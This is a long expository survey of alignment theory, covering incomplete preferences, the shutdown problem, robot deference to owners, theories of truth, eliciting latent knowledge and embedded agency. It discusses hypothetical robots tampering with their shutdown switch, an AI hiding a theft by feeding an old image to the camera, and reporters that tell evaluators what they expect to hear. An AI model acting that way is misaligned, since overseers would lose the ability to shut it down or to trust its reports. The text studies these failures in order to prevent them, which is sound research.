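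Thornley replied that the deal helps only because the vetoes are short-sighted. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule already accepts anchovy when it foresees a swap for pepperoni. An agent without foresight does not notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change. A designer or a training process could still complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, and Thornley grants that training might make this hard to avoid.

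He also showed that completing the preferences does not always help. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, choosing B would have led to A+, and in the other, choosing A would have led to B+. A short-sighted agent that picks A with probability p misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

so committing it to always pick A, or always pick B, changes nothing. The designer has to expect one kind of opportunity more often than the other.

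Wentworth objected that real agents do not know which trades will become available, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain opportunity as a lottery. If it thinks there is an even chance of being offered A+ later and would accept, choosing B now gives it a half chance of ending up with A+ and a half chance of keeping B. This reply works for an agent that has some expectations about future offers. Wentworth and Lorell's claim about designers and training therefore remains plausible, but they have not proved that rational agents must complete their preferences.

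### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's side of this argument into theorems. They require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next, so the preferences need not be transitive. Under Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable to it now and that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier point.

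An agent that follows this rule never settles on a plan that another available plan beats. The result covers agents that make a fresh plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. For agents that reason backwards from the last choice, Petersen proves the result without that condition. For agents that make one plan and stick to it, the result holds almost by definition.

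Another worry is that the rule gradually removes the gaps. Once the robot has swapped A+ for B, it will refuse A, and an observer might conclude that it prefers B to A. After enough such choices, the robot might behave exactly like a utility maximiser. Petersen calls this *trammelling*.

Petersen argues that this is harmless when the agent knows all its future choices. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick the hay arbitrarily. We can predict where it will end up from the direction it walks, but it had no preference at the start. When unexpected choices arise between the same final options, Petersen proves that the agent can still choose arbitrarily among those it originally found acceptable. If new options appear too, some gaps in the agent's preferences may close. But when the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two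 in different classes, at least as many options remain open to arbitrary choice as there are classes.

This last result requires that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. Many ordinary preferences don't meet this condition. A plan with 25 parcels and 9 quiet hours is better than both A and B, so the robot can compare that plan with each of them, but it cannot compare A with B.

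### Agents that do not care how long they run

Thornley studies these preferences because of the *shutdown problem*, which is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. He proved that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly, and that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

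He proposes building an agent that has preferences only between courses of events with the same time until shutdown. It prefers delivering twenty parcels before tonight's shutdown to delivering ten, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many parcels it delivers in each.

Agents also need a rule for choices that change the probability of shutdown. Thornley has the agent compare its options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. If one option is at least as good for every length and better for some, the agent prefers it. Suppose the robot delivers 20 parcels a day and has a 1 per cent chance of running for another 300 working days. It could spend half of today tampering with the switch to raise that chance to 10 per cent.

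| Act | Parcels if it shuts down tonight | Parcels if it runs on | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 20 | 6,020 | 80 |
| Tamper with the switch | 10 | 6,010 | 610 |

A robot that maximises expected parcels tampers with the switch. Thornley's robot still prefers to deliver as many parcels as it can in whatever time it has, but it leaves the switch alone because working normally is better in both of the middle columns.

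If tampering doesn't reduce the number of parcels, the rule does not prevent it. Tampering and not tampering are then equally good for each length, and the robot might do either. Thornley can reply that resisting shutdown nearly always involves some loss, but the protection depends on that loss.

Wentworth raised a related objection in reply to Petersen. An agent that can choose arbitrarily between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does may pick one and then make sure it happens. The owner cares about what the agent actually does, so it helps little that the other plan was also permissible at the start. This seems a serious objection to relying on incomplete preferences alone. Thornley's comparison by length answers it in cases where interfering would set back the agent's other goals.

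The agent may also have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist a change to that preference, because the change could lead it to choose y, which it now considers worse. If it has no preference between x and y, it considers neither worse, so it lacks this reason to resist acquiring one. Thornley called this "a serious limitation". He considered training the agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake, but said he would not want to rely on that. He also planned to examine an argument by Timothy L. Williamson that such agents often do have a reason to keep their gaps, because filling them would lead to other choices that the agent now considers bad.

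### When a robot should defer to its owner

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, starts from the human's preferences instead of the machine's. In their model, a human knows her own utility function and the robot does not. She sends the robot a set of comparisons between possible acts, which it uses to update its beliefs about her utilities. When the robot then considers a new act, it can carry out the act, do nothing, or defer, which means letting her approve the act or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximise her utility.

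A simplified case shows how the model works. The robot is considering a new route that is worth either 10 or −10 to its owner, compared with 0 for doing nothing. It has a credence p that the route is good, and its owner makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time:

- Taking the route has an expected utility of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
- Deferring has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1.

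The robot does best to defer when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, its own judgement is more reliable than hers. If she never made mistakes, deferring would always be at least as good as the alternatives.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version with a continuous range of utilities. If the human is fully rational, the robot never gains by avoiding her supervision. If she makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her utilities. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The three methods of approximating that uncertainty gave similar results.

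Suppose the owner values both parcels and quiet, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and has to say whether A or B is better. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she settles on a rate each time she is asked, and that the rate may vary. She may then choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Although she is perfectly rational, she looks to the robot like someone who makes mistakes, and a robot with no uncertainty will stop deferring to her. They propose letting her answer that she cannot compare the two, and having the robot learn several utility functions.

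They regard this as a flaw in how companies align language models, since the people who compare two answers usually have to pick one. With several utility functions, they prove only that deferring to a rational human is never *dominated*, meaning that no alternative beats it. Another act may be incomparable with deferring, and in that case the theorem does not require the robot to defer.

### Utilities in strict priority

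Benavoli and colleagues then add a shutdown instruction to the model. They want the robot to comply whatever the instruction says, and they want the value of complying not to depend on the task. Under these conditions, the utility of an act is the sum of two parts, one for whether the robot shuts down and one for the task. The first part has to depend on the instruction, because a robot that always valued staying on would block shutdown and one that always valued shutting down would cause it.

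The reward for complying is difficult to set. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1,000 stopped the robot from tampering with its switch when tampering offered a 10 per cent chance of delivering 6,000 more parcels. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, tampering is worth 10 + 1,200 − 1,000 = 210, against 20 for working normally, so the robot tampers. Any finite penalty fails once the stakes are high enough. An infinite reward for complying also fails, because every obedient act would be worth infinity and the robot would have no reason to prefer good deliveries to bad ones.

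Their answer is a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares two acts by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only if they tie. No number of parcels can outweigh disobedience, but the robot still prefers more parcels to fewer. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that one value is infinitely larger than another. They violate the continuity axiom, which is the axiom that money-pump arguments support least.

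Strict priority works less well when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot whose first priority is not to kill anyone. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot might refuse to drive. They think shutdown avoids most of this problem because the instruction is clear. But their model lets the robot choose directly whether to comply. If the robot's attempts to comply could fail, it might spend all its time making its switch slightly more reliable, because even a tiny gain in obedience would outrank any delivery.

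Benavoli and colleagues present uncertainty, incompleteness and strict priority as necessary for safe AI. In their proofs, they assume that the robot should maximise human preferences, that it reasons in a Bayesian way, and that human error follows particular patterns. They also assume that people never make mistakes about the shutdown instruction. They leave the question of how to build a system with such utilities to future work.

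### Two ways to relax independence

Other theories keep a complete ranking but give up the independence axiom. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* lets an agent care about how good and bad outcomes are distributed, as well as about their average. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight than expected utility does to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the robot at the bridge has a credence of 0.2 that the bridge is closed, crossing is then worth −10 + 0.64 × 20 = 2.8. The detour is worth 4, so the robot takes it. It would cross only if its credence in "closed" were below about 0.16, compared with 0.3 under expected utility.

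With more than two outcomes, the agent starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. This permits the Allais choices. Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| P: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Q: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.99 |
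| R: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.012 |
| S: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.020 |

The risk-weighted agent chooses P over Q and S over R, as many people do. These choices still expose it to the money pump unless it judges whole plans instead of single steps.

Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, also transforms probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which people treat a 1 per cent chance as 5 per cent and a 99 per cent chance as 95 per cent. This would explain why someone might accept a £90,000 settlement instead of a 99 per cent chance of £100,000 in court. Buchak defends her formula as a standard for rational choice, and evidence about people's habits does not establish such a standard.

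Scott Garrabrant has proposed *geometric* averaging, which multiplies values and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing. Suppose two people share a robot and prefer different routes. Each gets a utility of 9 from their own preferred route and 1 from the other's. Whichever route the robot takes, the geometric average is √(9 × 1) = 3. If the robot tosses a coin, each person has an expected utility of 5, and the geometric average is √(5 × 5) = 5. By this measure, the coin toss is better than either route because it is fairer.

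This violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good routes to be exactly as good as either route. The violation comes from combining two kinds of average, an ordinary one over the coin and a geometric one over the people. An agent that took geometric averages over chances alone would maximise the expected logarithm of each outcome's value, which is ordinary expected utility as long as all the values are positive.

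Garrabrant's rule gives a reason to break independence when an agent acts for several people with competing interests, but it also makes the result depend on each person's zero point. If we add 10 to both of one person's utilities, the geometric average becomes √(19 × 1) ≈ 4.4 for that person's favourite route, √(11 × 9) ≈ 9.9 for the other person's favourite and √(15 × 5) ≈ 8.7 for the coin toss, so the robot now takes the other person's route every time. In expected utility theory, such a change is meaningless, so a designer who uses geometric averages has to justify the zero points separately.

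### Preferences as a stand-in for values

These theories all change how preferences work but still take preferences as the starting point, an assumption that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge. They describe the dominant *preferentist* approach as four claims: that people's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and that it is aligned with many people if it satisfies their aggregate preferences.

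Their central objection is that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. An owner choosing between more parcels and more quiet may be deciding on a rate of exchange for the first time, not reporting one she already had. A system that treats her answer as a measurement of a fixed utility function will apply it in situations she never considered. Vectors or ranges of utilities can represent the missing comparisons, but they do not record why she values quiet, and her reasons matter when circumstances change.

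Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to settle on a rate of exchange between values. For a general assistant, they propose standards that fit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects agree on. These standards would give the system guidance that preferences alone do not. But they can also conflict, as when an assistant has to be both frank and kind, so the system would still need some way to choose between incomparable options.

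In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how alignment research treats values. They collected 576 papers that cite four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback, then read and annotated 94 that dealt substantially with value alignment. Most of these do not define values and rely on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex ideas, which differ between cultures, to choices between two options. They also worry that researchers increasingly use AI models in place of human judges, which could leave people fewer ways to contest the values in a system.

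Their sample supports a claim about one influential line of research better than one about the whole field. They chose papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite work on learning from feedback, and such papers are likely to rely on preferences.

Defenders can accept much of this criticism and still use utility functions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that a model should capture important patterns, not every detail. A utility function can include fairness, regret or other people's welfare, so it need not be selfish or concern only money. Habits and rules of thumb may also give nearly the same results as the full calculation with less effort. Replacing one utility function with a set also makes the computation harder and leaves open how to choose when the functions disagree.

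The defence is reasonable when the gaps are small or rarely affect a decision. The small-improvement test is one way to check this. Suppose an owner picks A over B half the time, and picks A+ over A 99 times in a hundred. The Boltzmann formula for error-prone choice gives A and B the same utility, so it predicts that she also picks A+ over B 99 times in a hundred. If she picks B over A+ about half the time, no single utility function fits all three results under that formula, and more comparisons of the same kind will not produce one.

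## Truth as a match between belief and world

An owner who wants her robot to deliver more parcels wants the parcels to arrive, so a log that lists undelivered parcels as delivered would not satisfy her. Her preference is about the world, and so is the robot's belief that the bridge is closed. Alignment arguments rely on this connection between preferences, beliefs and the world when they describe machines that pursue goals in the world or tell people what they know.

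### The correspondence theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic idea of the correspondence theory is that a belief or statement is true if it corresponds to the way things are. The theory's modern history begins with G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, who at first rejected it. In 1899 Moore thought it led to idealism, the view that reality depends on the mind.

*Truth in the Culture War* (2019) quotes a narrow definition of truth as correspondence to a fact and a broad one that covers any view of truth as a relation to reality. Anyone who uses the narrow definition has to explain what facts are, but alignment writers usually need only the broad one. The essay also distinguishes what makes a claim true from what justifies someone in believing it. For example, a person's evidence about the number of rocks in a bucket can change while the number stays the same,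 and only the actual number makes a claim about it true or false.

Many alignment writers know the correspondence theory through the contrast between map and territory. Alfred Korzybski wrote in the 1930s that a map is not the territory it represents, but a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. Yudkowsky popularized the contrast among people who later worked on AI safety. In his story "The Simple Truth", a shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. When the bucket is empty, he knows that every sheep is back, though emptying it by hand would not bring back a lost sheep.

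*The Useful Idea of Truth* makes the same point with a psychology experiment. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Asked where Sally will look, children under four usually answer "the box", where the marble is. Older children answer "the basket", because they distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

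### Tarski's schema and deflationism

The logician Alfred Tarski described truth through statements of this form:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side mentions a sentence and the right side describes snow. Every sentence of the language has one such statement, and Tarski required a definition of truth to imply all of them.

Correspondence theorists and *deflationists* both accept the schema, but only correspondence theorists add that a sentence is true because of its relation to the world. Deflationists hold that calling "the bridge is closed" true amounts to asserting that the bridge is closed. Physics explains why snow is white, and a dictionary explains what "snow is white" means. Once we have both explanations, deflationists see no relation of correspondence left to explain.

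Yudkowsky's essay considers dropping the word "true". Instead of "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true", one could write "Jane believes 'the sky is blue'; also, the sky is blue". An AI could handle every particular case this way, but the essay argues that the AI would still need a concept of truth for general lessons, for example that accurate maps are more likely to get people to the airport on time, or that drawing an accurate map requires going out to look.

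Deflationists can agree, because they think the word "true" exists for such generalisations. Saying "Everything in the manual is true" saves someone from repeating the whole manual. The essay therefore gives a good reason for an agent to have the concept of truth, but not a reason to prefer the correspondence theory to deflationism.

Neither the schema nor the word "true" explains what connects "snow" with snow. People who share a language can usually take that connection for granted, but engineers who want to know what a machine believes must first find out which of its internal states are about which things.

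### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to copy their ratings, and the system searches for plans that lead to highly rated videos. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera shows an old picture of it may get the top rating.

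For example, suppose proper guarding keeps both the diamond and its image in place with probability 0.9. Playing an old picture guarantees the image but leaves the diamond in place with probability 0.5.

| What has a utility of 1 | Expected utility of guarding | Expected utility of playing an old picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera shows a diamond | 0.9 | 1.0 | Old picture |
| The diamond is in the vault | 0.9 | 0.5 | Guarding |

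The two agents agree about every probability, and both maximise expected utility. They differ only in whether their goal concerns the image or the diamond.

The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the AI what happened than have safety depend on her sensors outmatching her own AI. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So they add a *reporter*, a part of the system that uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

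To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayesian network. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the human's terms.
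- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Does the AI believe the diamond is there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and plays an old picture | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |
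| A thief leaves a fake that fools the AI too | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The reporters agree in the first two cases, so training on such scenes cannot distinguish them. In the third, the human simulator does not report the one fact the owner needs. In the fourth, the direct translator's answer is false but accurately reports what the AI believes.

Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 100 scenes out of 100,000, the human simulator copies every mistake and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator loses marks on all 100. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and training an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be wrong. Even if these measures removed every mistake, the two reporters would get equal scores, so training would still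 not favour the direct translator.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to use pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and a thief has stolen it in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, while the direct translator can give different ones, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a bad reporter might earn the reward by varying its answers with some hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

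*Prizes for ELK proposals* explicitly assumes that both networks reflect the same reality and that some translation between them exists. This is realism about the diamond, but it does not require a particular theory of truth. A deflationist can also want the diamond to be in the vault and want the AI to answer "yes" only if it is. The example requires a goal and a belief that are about the diamond, and a machine whose concepts have some counterpart in the owner's.

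### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn these distinctions into definitions. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is *truthful* when Y = y. It is *honest* when no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model A, given what the agent observes:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible value y′

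When the robot at the bridge has a credence of 0.53 that the bridge is closed, its honest answer is "closed", which is false if the bridge is open. An agent with a credence of 0.99 would give the same answer, so an answer can be honest in this sense without showing how unsure the agent is.

It is always possible to be honest, even though nobody can be truthful about everything. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide in suitable environments for an agent with enough information and ability, because its best guesses are then correct. This suggests that developers could teach honesty by rewarding true answers.

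Correct training labels don't determine what an AI learns to do outside training. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. An AI could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies do equally well in training, but they give different answers about faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. They prove that if a training method favors none of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent will simulate it.

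The impossibility result does not show that dishonesty is likely. It does not cover training methods that might favour honest agents because they are simpler or take less computation, or methods that inspect the AI's internal states, such as probes for truth in language models. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the hardest part of translating between them.

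### Doing without the territory

In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Gordon Worley objects that the correspondence theory must assume a territory before anyone can decide what is true. He prefers to call a belief true to the extent that it predicts experience. The map then consists of predictions and the territory of experience. People may still infer that an external world exists, but their concept of truth does not presuppose it.

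This is close to *pragmatism*, which explains truth through inquiry and practice. Charles Sanders Peirce took truth to be the opinion investigators would eventually settle on, and William James connected it with what proves good to believe. Worley considers truth a kind of usefulness for a purpose.

Worley also gives a reason from alignment. He found that assuming an objective world made it tempting to look for a fundamental feature of the universe to align AI with, when the standard has to come from what humans value. A reader replied that one can believe in an objective universe and still deny that facts about it settle what anyone ought to do. That reply seems right, since the mistake Worley describes is about where values come from rather than whether an objective world exists.

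The same reader asked Worley to imagine people living inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One of them claims that a complete list of the cells' states exists, although no inhabitant could write it down. The claim is correct, and she can support it by testing its predictions. Worley granted that she could become almost certain of it, but wanted her to treat it as a hypothesis rather than a starting assumption. That leaves little disagreement between him and his critics, because the correspondence theory defines truth without requiring anyone to be certain of an external world.

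Other examples distinguish truth from prediction. A stopped clock that reads ten o'clock gives the right time to someone who happens to look at ten. In Yudkowsky's example, a photon travels so far that, because the universe is expanding, nothing that happens to it can ever affect us. We can still reasonably believe that it continues to exist, and whether things continue to exist at that distance would matter to anyone deciding whether to send a colony ship that far.

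The vault is a harder case for Worley. Suppose the owner never opens it and the false picture never fails. "The diamond is in the vault" then correctly predicts everything she will ever see, so his account seems to count it as true. He could include what she *would* see if she opened the door, but that depends on what is in the vault, whether or not anyone looks. Peirce's account has a similar problem if the thief destroys every trace, because no investigation would then discover the theft. Prediction is a good way to test beliefs, but a machine that defined truth as successful prediction could make the same mistake as the machine whose goal is a diamond on camera.

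### What makes a map about something

Demski accepts the map–territory distinction but thinks it doesn't explain how a map represents anything. Ink on paper represents a city only because people draw and read maps. If beliefs are maps in the head, they seem to need a reader inside the head, whose own beliefs need another reader, and so on.

Resemblance does not explain what a belief is about. A map carries as much information about a city as the city carries about the map, because mutual information is symmetric, yet the city is not about the map. A theory based on resemblance also has difficulty accounting for error. Someone blindfolded in Paris who believes she is in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of her surroundings, and that picture is still about her surroundings even though it does not resemble them.

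Demski's answer is *teleosemantics*, a theory from the philosophy of mind in which a symbol is about whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. For example, the mapmaker changes the map to fit the city and leaves the city alone. One reader worried that this only moves the problem to the mapmaker's mind, because the concepts there need the same explanation. The reply was that some of this optimisation, such as natural selection, doesn't need a mind.

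Christiano and colleagues use a similar idea when they discuss what an AI knows. They list signs of knowledge rather than define it. One sign is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks something in the world, and that this tracking lowers the AI's training error.

Teleosemantics has trouble determining what a signal is about when two things occur together during optimisation. Philosophers have long debated whether a signal in a frog's brain is about flies or about small dark moving things, since catching a small dark moving thing usually meant catching a fly. The same question arises for the reporter, because in training "yes" earned a reward when the diamond was there, which was also when people thought it was there. One could argue that training optimised the answers to match people's opinions, in which case the human simulator's "yes" accurately reports an opinion. Teleosemantics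 helps explain what it would mean for an answer to be about the diamond, but not how trainers can get such an answer. Demski suggests that the vault problem may depend less on what the AI's states mean than on the information they carry.

An agent that chooses every word for its effects also seems never to optimise its statements for accuracy, so under teleosemantics they would, oddly, have no meaning. Demski does not accept that conclusion, because he thinks an agent with other goals can still adopt accuracy as a dependable subgoal, for example when it cooperates with others to build a shared picture of the world.

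### Degrees of truth

Richard Ngo objects to the idea that every statement is simply true or false. In one of his examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the answer is yes, in the cells of the aubergine. In another, a shop described as "500 metres away" is only roughly that far. Ngo thinks statements like these are true in some senses and false in others, and that truth comes in degrees. A credence does not capture this, because it measures confidence that a statement is simply true.

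The earlier example of a barrier that stops only wheeled machines raises the same difficulty. "The bridge is closed" is true for the robot and false for a pedestrian, and observing the barrier further will not settle which answer is correct.

Wentworth replied that degrees of truth obscure what matters in each example. The useful question about the refrigerator is which meaning the speaker intended, and the error in the distance to the shop is measured in metres, not degrees of falsehood. A Bayesian can treat the intended meaning as a hidden variable and use the conversation to update beliefs about it.

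Ngo answered with the example of a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. The prediction doesn't specify whether humanity would count as extinct if people had turned themselves into another species or uploaded their minds to computers. If the friend never considered these cases, there may be no fact about what he meant. Wentworth accepted this and said that the variable could stay uncertain even for someone who knew every physical fact about the friend and the world.

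Ngo later objected that this treats vagueness as uncertainty, and that only uncertainty obeys the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of at least 0.8 because it is roughly true. Every point on a sphere is equally far from the centre, so they must also give a credence of at least 0.8 to "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre", which is plainly false.

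Wentworth's side can answer that the inference fails because "sphere" changes meaning partway through, so the failure is not evidence against the laws of probability. The first statement is acceptable if "sphere" means something approximately round, but the second follows only if it means an exact sphere. Demski similarly observes that people usually respond to such arguments by faulting the shift in meaning and keeping the rule of inference.

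Demski still defends degrees of truth as a step in the right direction. Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald, but if Jeff counts as bald, then Sid, who has less hair, must count too. Degrees of truth record this ordering and let each context set its own threshold, though Demski grants that a single scale captures only a small part of how meaning depends on context. His other reason for using degrees is Tarski's proof that a sufficiently rich language cannot define its own truth.

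### Judging whole models

Ngo has since said that his main point was about models, and that most formal accounts of degrees of truth are of little use. A model, in his sense, is a structure that represents some part of the world, such as a sphere that stands for the Earth. Within the model, every point on the surface is exactly the same distance from the centre. Whether the model is close to the truth is a separate question about the model as a whole. A sphere with a radius of 6,371 kilometres stays within about 20 kilometres of the Earth's solid surface, which is accurate enough for astronomy but useless for choosing a ski slope.

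Scientific theories provide a stronger argument than vague words do. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so Ngo concludes that it is not completely true, yet it is closer to the truth than Newton's theory, which is closer than Aristotle's. A Bayesian who is certain that all three are strictly false must give each a credence of 0, so those credences cannot rank them by closeness to the truth. This is another case of the problem of misspecified hypotheses.

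One reader doubted that models are an alternative to statements, because a computer program that makes predictions is a string of bits, and "bit 37 is a 1" is a statement, even if it means little on its own. This shows that true-or-false statements can describe a model, but it does not provide a measure of how close the model is to the world. Ngo admits that he has no such measure either. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to define one and failed. In machine learning, a model's average error can serve as a measure, but it depends heavily on the choice of test data.

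Ngo thinks Bayesian habits make it too easy to treat a number based on speculation like one based on a detailed model. He concludes that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody has a detailed model of it. A reader agreed with much of the criticism but questioned this inference, and suggested that a theory such as infra-Bayesianism might handle that kind of ignorance. The inference does need further argument, since a lack of good models counts against confident reassurance as much as against confident alarm.

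### Theories as traders

In a 2026 follow-up, Ngo looks for a formal account of scientific reasoning in logical induction, which he had earlier dismissed as one more way to assign credences to statements. He compares its traders to scientific theories. Unlike the hypotheses of a Bayesian learner, traders can specialise in a few questions, several can be right at once, and new ones keep arriving. A trader that bets successfully gains wealth and influence over prices, so its wealth might measure how true its model is.

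The comparison is incomplete because a trader earns money only from what happens after it starts trading, while scientists also give a theory some credit for explaining old results. They give less credit for this than for a new prediction, because someone may have designed the theory to fit the old results. Solomonoff induction can treat old and new evidence alike because its preference for short programs already penalises that kind of fitting. Scientists, however, have no exact way to measure the complexity of a theory that exists partly in their heads.

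Wealth also differs from truth. If a trader with $100 divides its money among ten nearly identical copies, each has $10, but none is less accurate than the original. A trader that agrees with every market price makes almost nothing, even if the prices are accurate, while one that is usually wrong can get rich from a single correct bet against the market. A reader added that the published algorithm assigns traders' budgets largely arbitrarily, so wealth there is weak evidence of which traders have the best models.

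Ngo suggests asking what a measure of truth would be used for. One use is deciding how far to rely on a model instead of habits and traditions that have worked before. A robot with an excellent model of the river could rely on that model even when it implies a strange route, but a robot with a poor model would do better to take the road that other drivers use.

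## When the agent is part of the world it describes

The robot at the bridge has reasoned about a river, a road and a sensor, but never about itself. A real robot is also on the road, and other drivers react to it. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, he can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her decision is one of the facts about it. The ideal agents of decision theory, including AIXI, are in Alexei's position.

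### A map inside the territory

A complete map of the robot Emmy's world would have to include Emmy and the map itself. If Emmy has a terabyte of memory, a full record of that memory would take up the whole terabyte and leave no room for anything else. Emmy's map therefore has to leave out detail about both the robot and its surroundings. Emmy can still reason about itself, because a program can contain a description of its own source code, which may be far shorter than a full record of its memory.

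A worse problem arises when a description changes what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. Even with unlimited paper and perfect eyesight, the mapmaker cannot draw an accurate map, because the builders will depart from whatever map they see. This conflicts with the third assumption, that a belief is true when it matches a world that exists independently of it, because the road's route depends on the map.

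### Tarski's undefinability theorem

The mapmaker's problem resembles the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true.

Alfred Tarski turned the paradox into a theorem. The language of arithmetic can refer to its own sentences if each sentence has a code number, and it can express sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose it also had a formula "True" that obeyed Tarski's schema for every sentence in the language. One could then construct a sentence L for which both of these hold:

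- L if and only if "L" is not true (by construction)
- "L" is true if and only if L (by the schema)

Together they imply that "L" is true if and only if it is not true, so no such formula can exist. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states that arithmetic truth "is not definable" in the language of arithmetic itself. An agent that describes its beliefs in the same language as the rest of the world faces the same limit. It can't have a concept of truth that covers everything it can express.

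The usual response is to discuss the truth of one language only in a richer language, whose truth must in turn be discussed in a still richer one. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the objection that this second response leaves many ordinary properties undefined, along with the paradoxical ones, for an agent that reasons about itself.

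### A probability for a liar sentence

The objection comes from a paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who proposed a different repair. Their language does not contain its own truth predicate, but it does contain a symbol for the agent's own credences. They require the credences to obey the probability axioms and to satisfy a *reflection principle*. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

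if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

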